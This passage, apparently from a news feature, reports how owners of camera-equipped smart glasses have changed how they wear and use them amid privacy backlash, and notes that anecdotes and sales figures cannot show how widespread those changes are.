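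The best evidence of a change is in how owners use the glasses they already have. Engadget spoke to a handful of owners and prospective buyers, including Danielle. A videographer had not used his pair outside his home because he feared people would call him a creep, and an early adopter sometimes folds his glasses and hangs them on his shirt in crowds. A photographer had not changed his habits but had turned off cloud uploads. None of them had met hostility in person, but a parent at an open-air play accused The Economist's correspondent of secretly filming the young cast. He had lost the charging case a year earlier and was wearing the glasses as ordinary sunglasses.

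These are anecdotes from people who agreed to talk about the backlash, so they can't show how common such changes are. The sales figures can't show this either, because they still include pairs that people have stopped wearing, such as the one Danielle now calls "a fancy paper weight".
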